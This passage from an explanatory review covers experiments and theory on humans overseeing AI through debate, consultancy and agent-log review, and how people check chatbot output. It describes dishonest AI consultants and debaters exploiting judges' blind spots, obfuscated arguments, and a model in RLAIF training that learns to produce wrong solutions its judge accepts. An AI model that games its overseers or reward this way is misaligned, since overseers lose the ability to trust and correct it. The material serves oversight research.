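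### Premature endings and last-minute swings

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong judgment and labelled what went wrong, sometimes giving one session several labels. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies.

| What went wrong | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 (25%) | 2 (8%) |
| Judge stopped right after changing her mind | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
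| Judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side | 9 (38%) | 5 (20%) |
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 11 (46%) | 5 (20%) |
| Judge failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 13 (52%) |

A judge who stops after one round of debate has read only two opening statements, each written without knowledge of the other. Neither side has had a chance to rebut the other, so the judge loses much of the benefit of having two opposing debaters. In one such debate, about whether a character felt anything when he killed a man, the judge moved to 70% confidence in the wrong answer. The judge said they wouldn't normally decide in the first round, but ended the debate because they expected no useful follow-up.

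A last-minute swing is a similar mistake made later. The judge hears an argument that changes her mind, feels that it settles the matter and stops before the side she has abandoned can answer it. Under the satisfaction rule this is a natural place to stop, because a sudden insight is very satisfying. It is also risky, because her new view rests on the part of the debate that has had the least scrutiny.

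These counts don't prove that stopping early caused the mistakes. Michael and colleagues labelled only the sessions that ended wrongly, so their table doesn't show how many correct judgments also came after a single round. If a quarter of those did too, an early stop would be no sign of error. Another round would have raised accuracy from 84% to about 90% at most, if it had corrected all eight mistakes. That would be close to the ceiling, which the researchers put at 92.5% because some of the questions were flawed.

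In consultancy, stopping early was a minor problem. Judges usually kept asking questions but didn't get the evidence they needed. In one of the successful cases, the question was what people mainly gained by becoming a "changeling", someone with a surgically altered body. The consultant defended the wrong answer, superhuman powers, and quoted a phrase about the advantages of such bodies that broke off mid-sentence. The judge, at one point 75% sure of the wrong answer, kept asking for the words on either side of the quotations and eventually got the missing passage. It said that high pay had attracted few workers, so a law let convicts shorten their sentences by working as changelings. The judge ended up with the right answer, which the researchers describe as atypical.

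Participants recommended that judge's method and several others to each other in their meetings. They advised asking for the text around a quotation, or for a random part of the story that the consultant had avoided. They preferred to ask for evidence against the other answer rather than evidence for it, because a dishonest consultant can reply that the story contains no evidence for it. They also warned judges not to believe someone just because that person engages with their questions. Levine and McCornack's viewers made this mistake when they trusted people more for having been questioned. Dishonest consultants in these experiments learned to exploit it by appearing cooperative.

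### When judges can ask but can't choose when to stop

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories and questions from the same collection, but the experts were language models, mostly GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers recruited 30 paid annotators as judges and kept 21 after a trial period, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. Every session lasted three rounds, partly because Michael and colleagues had found that judges stop too early.

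In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, some judges only read a finished debate, while others could write to the debaters after each round to ask for clarification or say what they were unsure about. The two groups were equally accurate. The researchers found this surprising because questions let judges steer a debate towards whatever they are most uncertain about.

One explanation is that the opponent had already asked the important questions. A debater who has read the story knows which of the other side's claims are weak, and a judge who hasn't read it can seldom do better. The experiment had no consultancy without questions, so the result doesn't show that questions are useless when there is no opponent. Even in the version where human judges only read a consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions for them.

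Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Debate did significantly better than consultancy whether or not judges could ask questions. As in the earlier experiment, judges in consultancy most often erred because nobody got the dishonest consultant to reveal the key quotations. In debate, the most common cause of error was a weak argument by the honest side, usually because it had chosen poor quotations.

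Judges were also better calibrated with debate, where they tended to be underconfident. When they only read the debate, they were at least 75% confident in about 65% of their judgments, and 94% of those were right. Overall accuracy was 88%, so the remaining judgments must have been right about 77% of the time. Low confidence was therefore a useful sign that someone should check an answer again. Calibration looks better here than in the study by Michael and colleagues, where the most confident judges were overconfident, but judges in this experiment could not report more than 95% confidence or end a debate because they felt sure.

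Khan and colleagues also made the experts more persuasive, for example by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model predicted a judge would prefer. In tests with model judges, more persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, because the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, while more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. So although training on approval can make a lone AI's wrong answers harder to detect, it might help a judge see the truth when two AIs compete for that judge's approval.

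### Judges who already have an opinion

Overseers often have a view before they ask anything. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied 507 people with prior beliefs about ten developments in science and technology, such as controlled nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Across the study, roughly half began with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one.

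Each person chose between two more specific statements and gave a confidence level, then went through a debate or a consultancy with Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. There was no hidden text, and the software didn't verify any quotations.

The debate judges read a finished three-round debate and didn't ask any questions. According to the study, the consultancy judges asked questions in a chat of the same length.

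| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence | 58% to 68% | 57% to 73% |

The consultancy results are close to the pessimistic prediction about questioning. About two in five people changed their minds, roughly as often for the worse as for the better, and on average they ended up 16 points more confident but no more accurate. Debate also raised confidence, but nearly five people corrected a mistake for each one who gave up a right answer.

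The evidence for debate is less solid than the contrast suggests. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final score of 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than chance or than the consultancy group's 39 out of 80. The study does establish that people's answers improved significantly after reading a debate. It can't show why consultancy failed, because the two groups differed both in whether they heard one side or two and in whether they asked questions or just read.

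Another part of the study is relevant to when people stop questioning an AI. After reading a debate, 127 people discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes, with nothing new to consider except one another's opinions. Their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

People were still right more often when they were more confident. Carro and colleagues pooled the individual answers that people gave just after reading a debate. Of these, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those given with at least 75% confidence. An overseer who decided only once she was 75% confident would thus have been about as accurate as she felt, but she would have left many questions undecided.

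In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested debate on COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people tend to hold firmer views. Judges with mainstream or sceptical beliefs assessed factual claims, and debate again did better than consultancy. The human judges gained less than those in the study by Carro and colleagues, although they started from higher accuracy. Each of Rahman's judges also assessed several claims, while each of Carro's assessed only one, so what Rahman's judges learned in one session could have affected the next.

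### Why some debates don't help

In the first experiments of this kind, reported in two 2022 papers, Parrish and colleagues gave people arguments for both answers to questions from the same collection of stories, first without rebuttals and then with one round of them. Neither version made judges significantly more accurate.

Michael and colleagues offer several explanations. Their debaters always had to expect another round, in which an opponent could expose a false claim, and their judges could ask questions. Parrish's judges could also skim the story for 90 seconds, so they may have relied on what they saw there and paid little attention to the debate. The later results favour the last explanation, because Khan's judges, like Michael's, couldn't see the story at all. Khan's debates had a fixed length, and judges did just as well without asking questions, so neither an open-ended debate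 nor an active judge seems essential.

A more serious objection is that hiding the text may make debate look better than it is. When the judge can't see the text, each genuine quotation from a debater gives her evidence she couldn't get any other way. Khan and colleagues point out that if quotations weren't verified, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is true, and the judge couldn't tell. When they removed the quotations and left only the arguments, model judges became less accurate.

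Many real questions have no hidden text. An overseer judging a proof or a design may have all the material and still be unable to follow it. Kenton and colleagues, whose judges were all language models, found that without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge model for its own answer. Elasky and colleagues reported in 2026 that debate also failed to help on code and logic problems when the debating model was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These results come from model judges, which may already know the answer or may handle debates worse than people do. In Carro's study, people improved after debates that did not help several of the models tested. But the strongest results with human judges come from experiments with hidden stories.

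Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a different problem in physics debates they ran with human debaters. A dishonest debater could make an argument with so many steps that neither side could say where it went wrong, though both knew it did. Michael and colleagues didn't see much of this, probably because a question about a short story rarely needs a long chain of reasoning. Asking more questions may not help the judge here, since the honest debater can't answer them either.

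In all the experiments with human judges that compared debate with consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time, far more often than a good model would. Kenton and colleagues therefore also ran open versions, in which the AI chose which answer to defend. Their AI judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy, so debate's advantage doesn't depend entirely on making the consultant defend wrong answers. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with human judges.

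The rates from Michael's experiment give a rough idea of what would happen if an AI gave 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and judges accepted and rejected answers as often as they did with human experts.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | Right answers rejected (of 950) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing every time | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| Consultancy | 20 | 114 | 87% |
| Debate | 8 | 152 | 84% |

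Debate lets through the fewest errors, but it has the lowest accuracy of the three, because judges who expect either side to be right half the time reject many correct answers. Judges who knew that the AI was usually right would reject fewer of its answers, but would probably also miss more of its errors. How many more would depend on how they weighed the AI's record against the debate, which these experiments didn't measure.

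## Studies of how people check AI in practice

Judges in the debate experiments knew their job was to spot a false answer. Most people who use AI are trying to do something else, such as write a summary or a program, and nobody tells them when to be suspicious. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether people acted on false answers, but few measured doubt. Logs can show whether people checked an answer, but researchers mostly rely on self-reports to measure doubt.

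### Hesitating, asking and giving in

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu and colleagues logged the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people who did three tasks with a chatbot. Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's replies and told it to stand by them. They measured overreliance by how many of these errors appeared in people's summaries and travel plans and, for the ranking task, by how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

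A program then cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. In the ranking task, one pattern appeared only in groups with high overreliance. People paused for a long time on the task page, then typed and reworked a message to the chatbot, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" They still adopted its ranking. One participant who had argued with the chatbot wrote that "it convinced me".

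The pattern covered only nine people, and overreliance was scored for the whole task, so the link doesn't show that asking questions misled anyone. People who knew little about survival may have both asked more questions and relied more on the chatbot. The chatbot also never changed its position. Liu and colleagues suggest that these users sensed a problem but failed to look for outside evidence. However, the ranking task was meant to be done without outside evidence.

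Many people with low scores read the chatbot's reply once and then ranked the items themselves, while high scorers went back to it for item after item. One low scorer asked what conditions on the moon were like and how each item could be used, then worked out a ranking from the replies. People can use the answers to such questions to form their own judgment, whereas the hesitant users were asking the chatbot to defend a ranking it had already given them.

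Logs record what people did and in what order, but a pause looks the same whether someone is thinking hard or making tea.

### What people accept as good enough

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. Some used agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks by running commands and changing files. These users often relied on surface signs: the agent had finished, the output looked plausible, or the application ran. One interviewee would check a few functions and carry on without reading the code. Another said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the user's replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a request to fix whatever hadn't worked.

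Interviewees also checked less when they were rushed, when little was at stake, and after the AI had done well several times. A visible failure could make them start checking again. One found that an article cited by the AI didn't exist, and said this "snapped me out of it". Some said they knew when they were being careless, but others realised it only afterwards.

Interviews can reveal people's reasons, which logs don't record. But people can describe only the lapses they know about, so interviews miss errors that never caused visible trouble. A sample of twelve is also too small to show how common these reasons and lapses are.

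The same researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that the supplied tests flagged, and in two it had a hidden defect that the tests missed. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

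| How far people got | Hidden defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more in other ways. Most failures therefore came after some extra checking, and the largest drop was from cases where they checked anything to cases where they checked something relevant. For example, one program kept a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its work could easily miss this. A diagnostic test of the program itself, such as entering a charge and an equal refund, would expose the error at once because the balance should be zero.

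After three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had performed. In the next three tasks, they fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%, although they were no more likely to do extra checking. They chose more relevant checks and understood the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants' confidence hardly changed.

The effect of a visible failure seems to have worn off quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a flagged one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence, though it fits the finding that people search less thoroughly when targets are rare.

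The experiment also shows why pauses are hard to interpret. People spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed a hidden defect, and 43% when they missed one. In the ranking task, however, long pauses were associated with overreliance.

### Reviewing an agent's record

Many agents record their steps so that a person can review the work afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such reviews, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

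In the first study, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common error, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can follow one and still misread a price.

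For the third study, the researchers built a new display that kept the full record but added a checklist of the requirements the answer had to meet and a list of the agent's assumptions, both linked to the relevant steps. Each person judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows below were calculated from the published averages.

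| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected (of 24) | 2 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught errors faster with the new display, but they didn't catch more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. With the old display, people were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so low confidence was a useful warning. That difference disappeared with the new display.

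The checklist may have caused the rise in confidence, because it put a green tick beside any requirement that the agent's own record listed as met, even if the record was wrong. But with only 11 missed errors per display, the true rise could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

This kind of study can compare displays fairly because the same people use both, but it can't show how often people would open the record in everyday life. Several participants said they wouldn't make this much effort outside the study.

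### Who checks, and with what

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of the questions wrongly. People could question the chatbot, press a button for a web search, or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Most people either opened a source other than AI for all six questions (82 people) or never opened one (63). Whether the chatbot was right made no clear difference to whether people checked.

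People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something people had before the task, but they measured it afterwards. Someone who had looked up the answers and found half of them wrong might well have reported less trust as a result, so checking could partly explain the lower trust.

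People who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate than those who opened fewer, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict. When the chatbot was wrong, a friendly version with emojis roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it, compared with a neutral version.

One survey seems to contradict the finding about trust. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) asked 153 people, most of them daily chatbot users, whether they generally trusted a chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked information before acting on it. About 67% said they double-checked, and reported checking had no detectable correlation with trust (0.01, with a plausible range from −0.15 to 0.17). When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation was −0.12 (−0.28 to 0.04). The survey therefore rules out a strong tendency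 for trusting users to say they check less, but not a modest one.

The two results may be compatible, because "double-check" can mean different things. A trusting user who asks the same chatbot again could truthfully say that she double-checks. People's descriptions of their own habits can also be inaccurate. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 115 people said they checked other sources only under certain conditions, but according to the logs, only 54 participants opened non-AI pages for some questions and not others. So at least 61 of the 115 opened such pages either for every question or for none, although some of them may have used other AI tools for only some questions.

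Surveys are better suited to showing what people think is worth checking. In Pyae's sample, 68% said they always verified factual content, 52% numbers and only 37% creative ideas. Most respondents were students, largely in computing and engineering, so other users may differ.

### Data from an AI company

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) draws on 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January. In about 12% of them, Claude produced output such as a document, app or piece of code. Users in those conversations gave more direction, for instance by specifying a format, but questioned the results less. They were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning.

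The interviews suggest that a polished result may make people feel no check is needed. But Anthropic notes that users may have checked the work outside the chat, by testing the code or showing the document to a colleague, or that factual accuracy may have mattered less for these tasks. The sample also included only conversations with several exchanges, so it omits the clearest cases of stopping early, in which someone read one answer, felt satisfied and left.

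Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it acts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that review can become a habit. The company was explaining why it had made a more autonomous mode the default, so it had a reason to stress the weakness of manual review. The approval rate alone can't show that people have stopped checking. If 3% of requests were harmful, a user who approved 97% could be blocking every harmful one or none. The Decoder reports that, in another Anthropic study, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people gave it more autonomy as they gained experience. Experienced users may be growing careless, or they may have learned which tasks are safe to hand over.

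Usage data of this kind cover far more people than any experiment and record real work. But nobody can calculate a detection rate from them without knowing which outputs were wrong.

### When stopping early makes sense

Several people in the interviews and the coding experiment defended light checking, saying they would look harder if more were at stake, and the arithmetic often supports them. In the coding experiment, people spent about five minutes longer on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect than on those where they missed it. Suppose an AI is wrong one time in 20 and a five-minute check catches 40% of its errors. Someone who checks everything will catch, on average, one error in every 50 checks, which take just over four hours. That is too long to spend catching one error in lists of restaurants, but worthwhile for programs that handle a company's payments. A better-aimed check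 that catches 80% of errors in the same five minutes would halve the time needed to catch each error.

This defence works only if people stop checking because the stakes are low. But they stop at signs such as a finished task or a program that runs, which are the same whatever the stakes. Most participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues also seemed to follow a fixed habit, though all their questions were low-stakes, so the experiment can't show whether they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

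People can also misjudge the stakes, or leave someone else to suffer the consequences. Blanchard and colleagues cite a tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for misleading information its chatbot had given a customer, and courts in several countries that have penalised lawyers for submitting citations an AI had invented. Looking up a cited case takes a few minutes at most, so by the same reasoning those lawyers stopped checking too early.

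## How oversight protocols decide when questioning ends

The lawyers who submitted invented citations decided for themselves when to stop checking, as nearly all chatbot users do. Oversight protocols usually don't leave that decision to the questioner. Depending on the design, an exchange ends after a fixed number of rounds, when one side has no objections left, or when two AIs agree. What the judge can conclude from such an ending depends on assumptions about the AIs and her own judgment, some of which are doubtful.

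### An opponent who points to the flawed step

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, introduced debate as a protocol with the number of turns fixed in advance. A judge who feels satisfied after the first turn still has to hear the rest, including doubts she wouldn't have thought of.

The idea of debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge with little time can check the solution to a puzzle once someone shows it to her. She can't check a claim that the puzzle has no solution, but an opponent can refute a false claim by showing her a solution. More turns let her judge harder questions, such as whether a player can always win a game, because one debater can play the supposed winning strategy while the other tries to beat it. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do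 only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with modest memory and unlimited time. The proof assumes that the judge never makes a mistake within her limits and that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

*Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debates they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, gives an example small enough to follow in full.

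1. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20. The honest debater objects that there are eight.
2. The dishonest debater supports the total with two smaller claims: five primes up to 10, and four from 11 to 20. The second is true, so the honest debater challenges the first.
3. The dishonest debater splits that claim again, into three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The honest debater replies that there is only one between 5 and 10.
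4. The judge checks the numbers from 6 to 10, finds only 7, and rules against the dishonest debater on the whole question.

The judge did not have to count the primes up to 20. If each round halves the part in dispute, 20 rounds are enough to narrow a million-step argument to a single step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves more generally that a judge needs to inspect very little of a debate's transcript, even for complex problems.

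In this version, the debaters largely decide when to stop. Each can concede an objection or challenge it, and a challenge opens another round. When nobody challenges anything, or the debate reaches its depth limit, the judge rules on the last claim in dispute. If the debaters stopped before the limit, she should assume that the remaining claims have no obvious flaws, because an opponent would have pointed them out.

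### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues developed these rules after less formal debates failed. Their debaters argued about short, tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The judges were intelligent and motivated, could question the debaters, and spent about an hour on a debate, but they still did not reliably reach the right answer. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own.

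Stricter rules stopped some of this but left room for ambiguity. In the example about primes, "between 5 and 10" may or may not include 5. If it does, there are two primes in the range, but the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the count of two is wrong. A debater who never says which meaning they intend can switch to whichever one defends the part being challenged.

The honest debater can prevent this by cross-examining a copy of the opponent, restored to the moment when the opponent made the claim. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the honest debater will attack, so it can't tailor its answer. In the example, it answers that "between" means greater than 5 and at most 10, which makes the claim false. If it had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater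 can show the judge the contradiction.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that is thought to be larger and contains problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. Barnes and colleagues also found it promising in several physics examples. Researchers can easily copy an AI, but with human debaters they need a substitute for the copy. One option is to keep a teammate out of the room and later ask them the same question, though Barnes and colleagues had not tried this at the time of their report.

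A chatbot user who clears the conversation and asks again is doing something similar, though she has to think of the revealing question herself.

### Flaws that nobody can find

An opponent can point to a flawed step only after finding it. In some of the physics debates, the honest debater knew that an argument was wrong but couldn't locate the flaw. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* and had no solution to it.

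Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with prime numbers. If a number hundreds of digits long is the product of two large primes, computers can quickly show that it isn't prime but may be unable to find its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says such a number is prime, splits the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. Both debaters know the number isn't prime, but neither knows which range contains the factor. If the honest debater has to challenge one range, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right one.

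In this case, an opponent's failure to find a flaw is almost no evidence that the argument is true. The opponent would fail every time against a true argument and 999 times in 1,000 against this kind of false one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.001. The judge can't let a debater win just by insisting that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater could make the same complaint about any long, correct argument. The judge would then have to reject true claims whenever their proofs were too long to check.

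Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a solution called prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent no longer has to find the false step. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then has to dispute one of these probabilities, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is can't tell which of these estimates is wrong, so it gains nothing by hiding the flaw. The proof requires that nobody with limited computing power can tell the false step from the true ones, a condition cryptographers call computational indistinguishability.

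Under certain conditions, an honest debater can win this kind of debate with about as much computing power as its opponent. The main condition is that the honest side has a stable argument, meaning that its conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. If 1,000 steps are each 99.9% likely to be true and their errors are independent, the chance that all are true is 37%. A correct argument that depends on all 1,000 steps could therefore fail along with the false one.

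One way to make an argument stable is to support each step with several independent pieces of evidence and go with the majority. If five pieces are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. But if all five come from the same source, the figure stays at 90%, and the debate protocol cannot verify that the evidence is independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* explores this weakness, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had acknowledged. A person who reads five articles that all repeat one press release has the same problem.

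### Market making and settled beliefs

In 2020, Evan Hubinger proposed a different way to end questioning, in a protocol called market making. One model predicts what the judge will believe about a claim once she has heard all the arguments. A second model looks for the argument that would move her furthest from that prediction. She reads it, reports her new belief, and the process repeats. Training pushes the prediction towards a belief that no further argument from the second model would change.

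Suppose a judge starts out 60% sure of a claim, rises to 90% after a persuasive argument, falls to 30% after a rebuttal, and then stays close to 30% whatever else she reads. Someone who followed the satisfaction rule might have stopped at 90%. A well-trained predictor would predict 30% from the start. Some of the systems analysts Browne and Pitts described also stopped once their picture of the problem no longer changed, but nobody was trying to change it, whereas in market making a model constantly searches for anything that would change the judge's mind.

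A settled belief can still be false. The second model may be unable to find the argument that would correct it, as with an obfuscated proof, or the judge may hear that argument and wrongly dismiss it, or she may be stubborn. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suggest measuring the quality of a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. Researchers should test market making the same way, on questions whose answers they already know. If judges settle on the truth in 80% of such cases, a settled belief is useful but inconclusive evidence of the truth.

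### Judges with predictable weaknesses

In theory, debate can tolerate a judge who makes occasional random mistakes, since she can reconsider a question or ask someone else. Predictable mistakes are harder to deal with because debaters can aim for them. Suppose a judge is wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions, but a debater can choose among 100 unrelated questions on which to end the debate. The chance that she is wrong about at least one of them is 63%. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can steer towards a judge's blind spots in this way.

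The clearest test with people is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), in which 369 people each read a six-turn debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, by adding length, professional jargon or logical fallacies, or by anchoring the reader to an early piece of information. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. At that rate, a judge who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right about 51% of the time when the side accusing the innocent suspect was the only one using such a trick.

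Participants had to read both sides in full before they could decide, and this did not protect them. But the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so nobody answered the added fallacies, and this removed much of the protection that an opponent should provide. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had not pushed any of them the other way. The result therefore shows how much selected fallacies can sway people when no one answers them. An opponent that named the fallacy might have reduced the effect or learned to use fallacies too.

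One proposed safeguard lets the opponent of a claim overrule a small share of the judge's answers, say 1%, so the claim wins only if the case for it holds up despite that many errors. But it is hard to decide what the 1% should be a share of. If it is a share of the questions people normally face, trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that make up far less than 1% of them. The opponent could then overrule every answer that matters to the dispute, and even true claims would lose.

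Voudouris suggests juries instead, but warns that they help only when jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated. The table shows how often a majority would be right if jurors voted independently on two kinds of question. In the second row, a shared bias makes each juror more likely to be wrong than right.

| Chance that each juror is right | Majority of three right | Majority of seven right |
|---|---|---|
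| 70% | 78% | 87% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% |

On questions of the second kind, adding jurors makes the verdict worse. It also makes the verdict look more trustworthy, because people tend to take agreement among jurors as a sign that it is right.

Carro and colleagues tested juries by combining the verdicts of people who had read the same kind of debate. Individual verdicts were right about 61% of the time, majority votes 62.5%, and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%, so voting added only one to four points. The researchers calculated these votes from data they had collected for other comparisons, and they regard their jury results as preliminary.

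Juries of AI models are prone to shared errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single model, because the strongest models made mostly the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues had three copies of one model discuss a debate. When only one copy had the right answer, it gave that answer up 26% of the time, and when only one copy had the wrong answer, it corrected itself 18% of the time. With a mix of models and assigned personalities, these figures were roughly reversed. It is unclear whether the mix of models or the personalities helped, because the researchers changed both at once.

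### Using the verdict to train a model

Many researchers want debate verdicts mainly as a training signal, so that models learn to give answers that survive an opponent's attack. This demands more of the judge, because over thousands of rounds of training a model can learn what the judge gets wrong.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this by training a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters. The judge was a smaller Gemini model that stayed the same throughout training. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether it was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the model being trained first wrote a critique of the solution, and its reward rose as the solver's fell. The researchers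 knew the right answers but did not use them for training in either version.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy began to fall, because it had learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers trained a model directly on the right answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the slower decline matters more, since a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

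When the researchers made the judge weaker, the solver learned to fool it sooner, but an extra round in which the solver replied to the critique made up for this. They also had to limit critiques to 150 words, because without a limit the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. In a similar experiment the same year, Wells and colleagues found that solvers became more accurate but critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Neither experiment used human judges. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it artificially by limiting how much it could reason before it answered.

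*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to worry about even a few bad verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each attempt, a small number of wrong labels adds roughly that number of mistakes. A learner that sees only debate verdicts can do much worse. For any number *d* above 1, the paper constructs a problem that a learner can master after *d* mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge errs *k* times, every learner makes at least a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. So if *d* is 10, each bad verdict can add about ten times as many mistakes as a wrong label does in ordinary online learning, up to a constant factor. These are worst cases, and bad verdicts may add far fewer mistakes in typical problems.

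They also describe problems that two opposing debaters can never learn to solve but two cooperating ones can, after a fixed number of mistakes. An opponent helps test a claim, but a debater trying to win may choose arguments that teach neither side what the judge accepts as proof.

### When the AIs end the exchange by agreeing

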